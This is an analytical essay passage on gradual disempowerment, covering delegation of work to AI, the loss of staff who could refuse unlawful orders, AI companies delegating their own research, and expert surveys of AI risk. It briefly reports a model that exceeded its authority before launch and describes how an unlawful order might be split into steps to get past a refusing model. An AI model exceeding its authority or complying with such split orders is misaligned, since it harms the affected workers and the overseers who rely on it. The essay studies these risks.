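Specialists nevertheless consider the problem worth studying. In the *Expert Survey* (2025) on research into AI reliability and security, work on interactions between agents consistently ranked highly. The survey scored each area by importance multiplied by tractability, so a high rank means that experts would fund the work, not that they expect a disaster.

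### The argument for gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without a crash or an obvious error. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) listed the economic displacement of people and human enfeeblement among the social conditions that could lead to an AI catastrophe. They described these as possibilities rather than forecasts, and considered the AI systems of 2020 too limited to threaten humanity's survival.

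Krueger later helped develop the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). That paper argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they could not function without them. Employers need workers who turn up, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need customers. Applied to delegation, the argument has three premises:

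1. Competition rewards delegation. A firm that replaces its personnel department with an agent can charge less than one that doesn't, so even a reluctant managing director has to follow.
2. Delegation removes people whose consent institutions needed. A personnel department can object to a plan, delay it or go on strike, and this gives its members some influence over what the firm does.
3. The skills to take the work back fade. After ten years without recruiters, the firm has nobody who knows how to recruit, and few people elsewhere have learned.

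If all three hold, people might dislike the result and still be unable to change it. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, and it may not be traceable to a single mistaken decision. Uuk and colleagues likewise found in their review that systemic risks in the academic literature are typically cumulative and rarely have a single source, although they did not assess how plausible those risks are.

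The argument that delegation could cause large-scale harm depends on three premises: firms delegate work to AI, people lose the skills to do that work, and people lose their influence. If people lose influence but keep their skills, they can still take the work back. If they lose their skills but keep their power as voters, a government can pay to retrain them.

### Staff who could refuse an order

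Replacing staff with AI may also remove the people who could refuse an unlawful order. Suppose a managing director wants to dismiss everyone who has joined a union. Today she needs a personnel manager to choose the grounds, a clerk to stop the wages and someone in IT to close the accounts. Any of them could refuse, or tell a lawyer. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the same argument about armies and governments, where leaders who seize power have always needed many people to cooperate.

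If an order has to pass through ten people and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If ten copies of one model replace them, and the copies all respond alike with the same 20% chance of refusing, the chance of any refusal is 20%. Real colleagues influence each other and may all stay silent, so 89% is an overestimate for many workplaces, but ten people still provide more chances for an objection than one model does.

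The best reply is that a developer can train a model to refuse. A model that refused unlawful dismissals 99% of the time would be a better safeguard than ten nervous employees, and the managing director couldn't threaten it with dismissal. But she could try another vendor's model, or divide the order into steps that each look harmless, like the overtime cap and the new shift in the packer's case. An agent that refuses may also have no way to tell anyone outside the firm. The safeguard therefore depends heavily on who controls the model's training and instructions, a question that hardly arose when clerks did the work.

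### AI companies delegate their own research

AI companies provide the clearest current case of delegation. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised this work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures, and an outside auditor might distinguish leading from assisting differently.

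Even if the exact number is wrong, the direction matters because delegated AI research, unlike delegated warehouse scheduling, produces new models that can take over more of the work. Researchers are also the people best placed to notice when a model behaves badly, and they can threaten to leave if the company ignores them. That threat weakens as the company needs fewer researchers.

The figure supports the first premise better than the others. It shows fast delegation at a company in a very competitive industry, but not that Anthropic's researchers have lost influence over the company or forgotten how to do research. Supervising the work also takes some of the same skills as doing it, which may help preserve them if supervisors do more than approve.

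### Can organisations take the work back?

Some firms have reversed delegation. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive conceded that the emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again. Firms can also hold back a model despite competitive pressure. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its staff found that the model exceeded its authority.

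These reversals were possible because customers complained or staff noticed problems, and because enough qualified people were available. But a firm that wrongly rejects applicants receives few complaints. The supply of skilled people may also shrink if every firm delegates at once, because a profession that stops hiring beginners will later run short of experts.

There is some direct evidence that skills fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths during bowel examinations. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so a change in workload or patients could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, it appeared within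 months. But these doctors were still doing the examinations, and practice might well restore the skill they had lost.

Adoption is also uneven, as the McKinsey survey found, so competitive pressure builds more slowly. The more delegation improves a firm's results, the sooner the remaining firms would have to follow. If firms that delegate had 10% of a market and grew 5% a year faster than the others, they would need about 45 years to reach half the market, which leaves plenty of time to respond. If they grew 20% a year faster, they would need only about 12 years.

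Laws can also slow delegation, since penalties such as Uber's fine make it more expensive to go without human reviewers. But lawmakers can relax these rules, as Britain has done, and firms that profit from delegation have a reason to lobby for this.

The premise about consent is the weakest. Pensioners do little paid work but still have great political influence because they vote. Norway remains democratic even though its government receives large revenues from oil that few citizens help to produce. Supporters of the argument can answer that Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, and that governments elsewhere have used oil money to avoid depending on taxpayers. Both replies suggest that the outcome depends on how strong elections, courts and unions are at the time, so the loss of control is possible but not inevitable.

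For now, people also have leverage through physical work, which language models can't do. Even if an agent runs the whole office, the 500-person firm can't load a lorry without its packers. Staff in personnel, payroll and accounts would lose influence first, and they are also the most likely to see an unlawful instruction in writing.

### What 272 experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks for the five years to 2030 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

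Two of the risks match the dangers described here. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" includes the delegation of key decisions to AI. "Multi-agent risks" covers conflict, collusion and cascading failures among AI systems. Neither was among the five most severe risks or the five that experts most often chose as a top concern. Dangerous capabilities, the centralisation of power, and weapons and cyberattacks were on both lists.

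The experts still considered both loss of agency and multi-agent risks serious. For each of the 24 risks, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this for a world where current practices continue and for one where organisations and governments take cost-effective precautions. Even with precautions, the average estimate was above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five. Loss of agency and multi-agent risks were not among those five, so the average for each lies between 5% and 10%.

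The categories may understate concern about gradual disempowerment because they split it across three entries: competitive dynamics, the centralisation of power, and inequality and unemployment. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from centralised power at 18% if current practices continue and 11% with precautions. For competitive dynamics, the figures were 17% and 7%. The experts seem to expect precautions to do more to slow a race than to redistribute the power that results from it.

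In their comments, experts disagreed somewhat about how the risks relate. One suspected that interactions among millions of agents could be the main way people lose control, because society would depend on the agents too heavily to switch them off. Another considered such interactions a catalyst for other risks rather than a danger in themselves. A third put the chance of a catastrophic loss of agency at 10%, or 5% with precautions, because cheap controls seldom address gradual disempowerment.

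These percentages are opinions. Saeri and colleagues caution that their participants are specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. Participants rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, so 127 people rated loss of agency and 109 rated multi-agent risks.

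The severity scale probably suits sudden events better than slow ones. It has thresholds for deaths, financial losses and damaged infrastructure, but none for the loss of a profession's skills. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that gradual social change may be harder to picture on such a scale than a security failure. The five-year limit adds to the problem, because a loss of skills that takes a generation would barely have begun by 2030.

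The experts held the developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for addressing the risks, and considered users and the public most vulnerable to them. The team's summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adds that safeguards on AI models may not be enough when risks come from competition between companies or the replacement of human labour, and suggests competition policy and labour protections as well. A single employer can't provide either of these; the managing director can make sure a recruiter stays in practice and choose a different vendor from her neighbours, but she can't find out whether the other nine warehouses have done the same.
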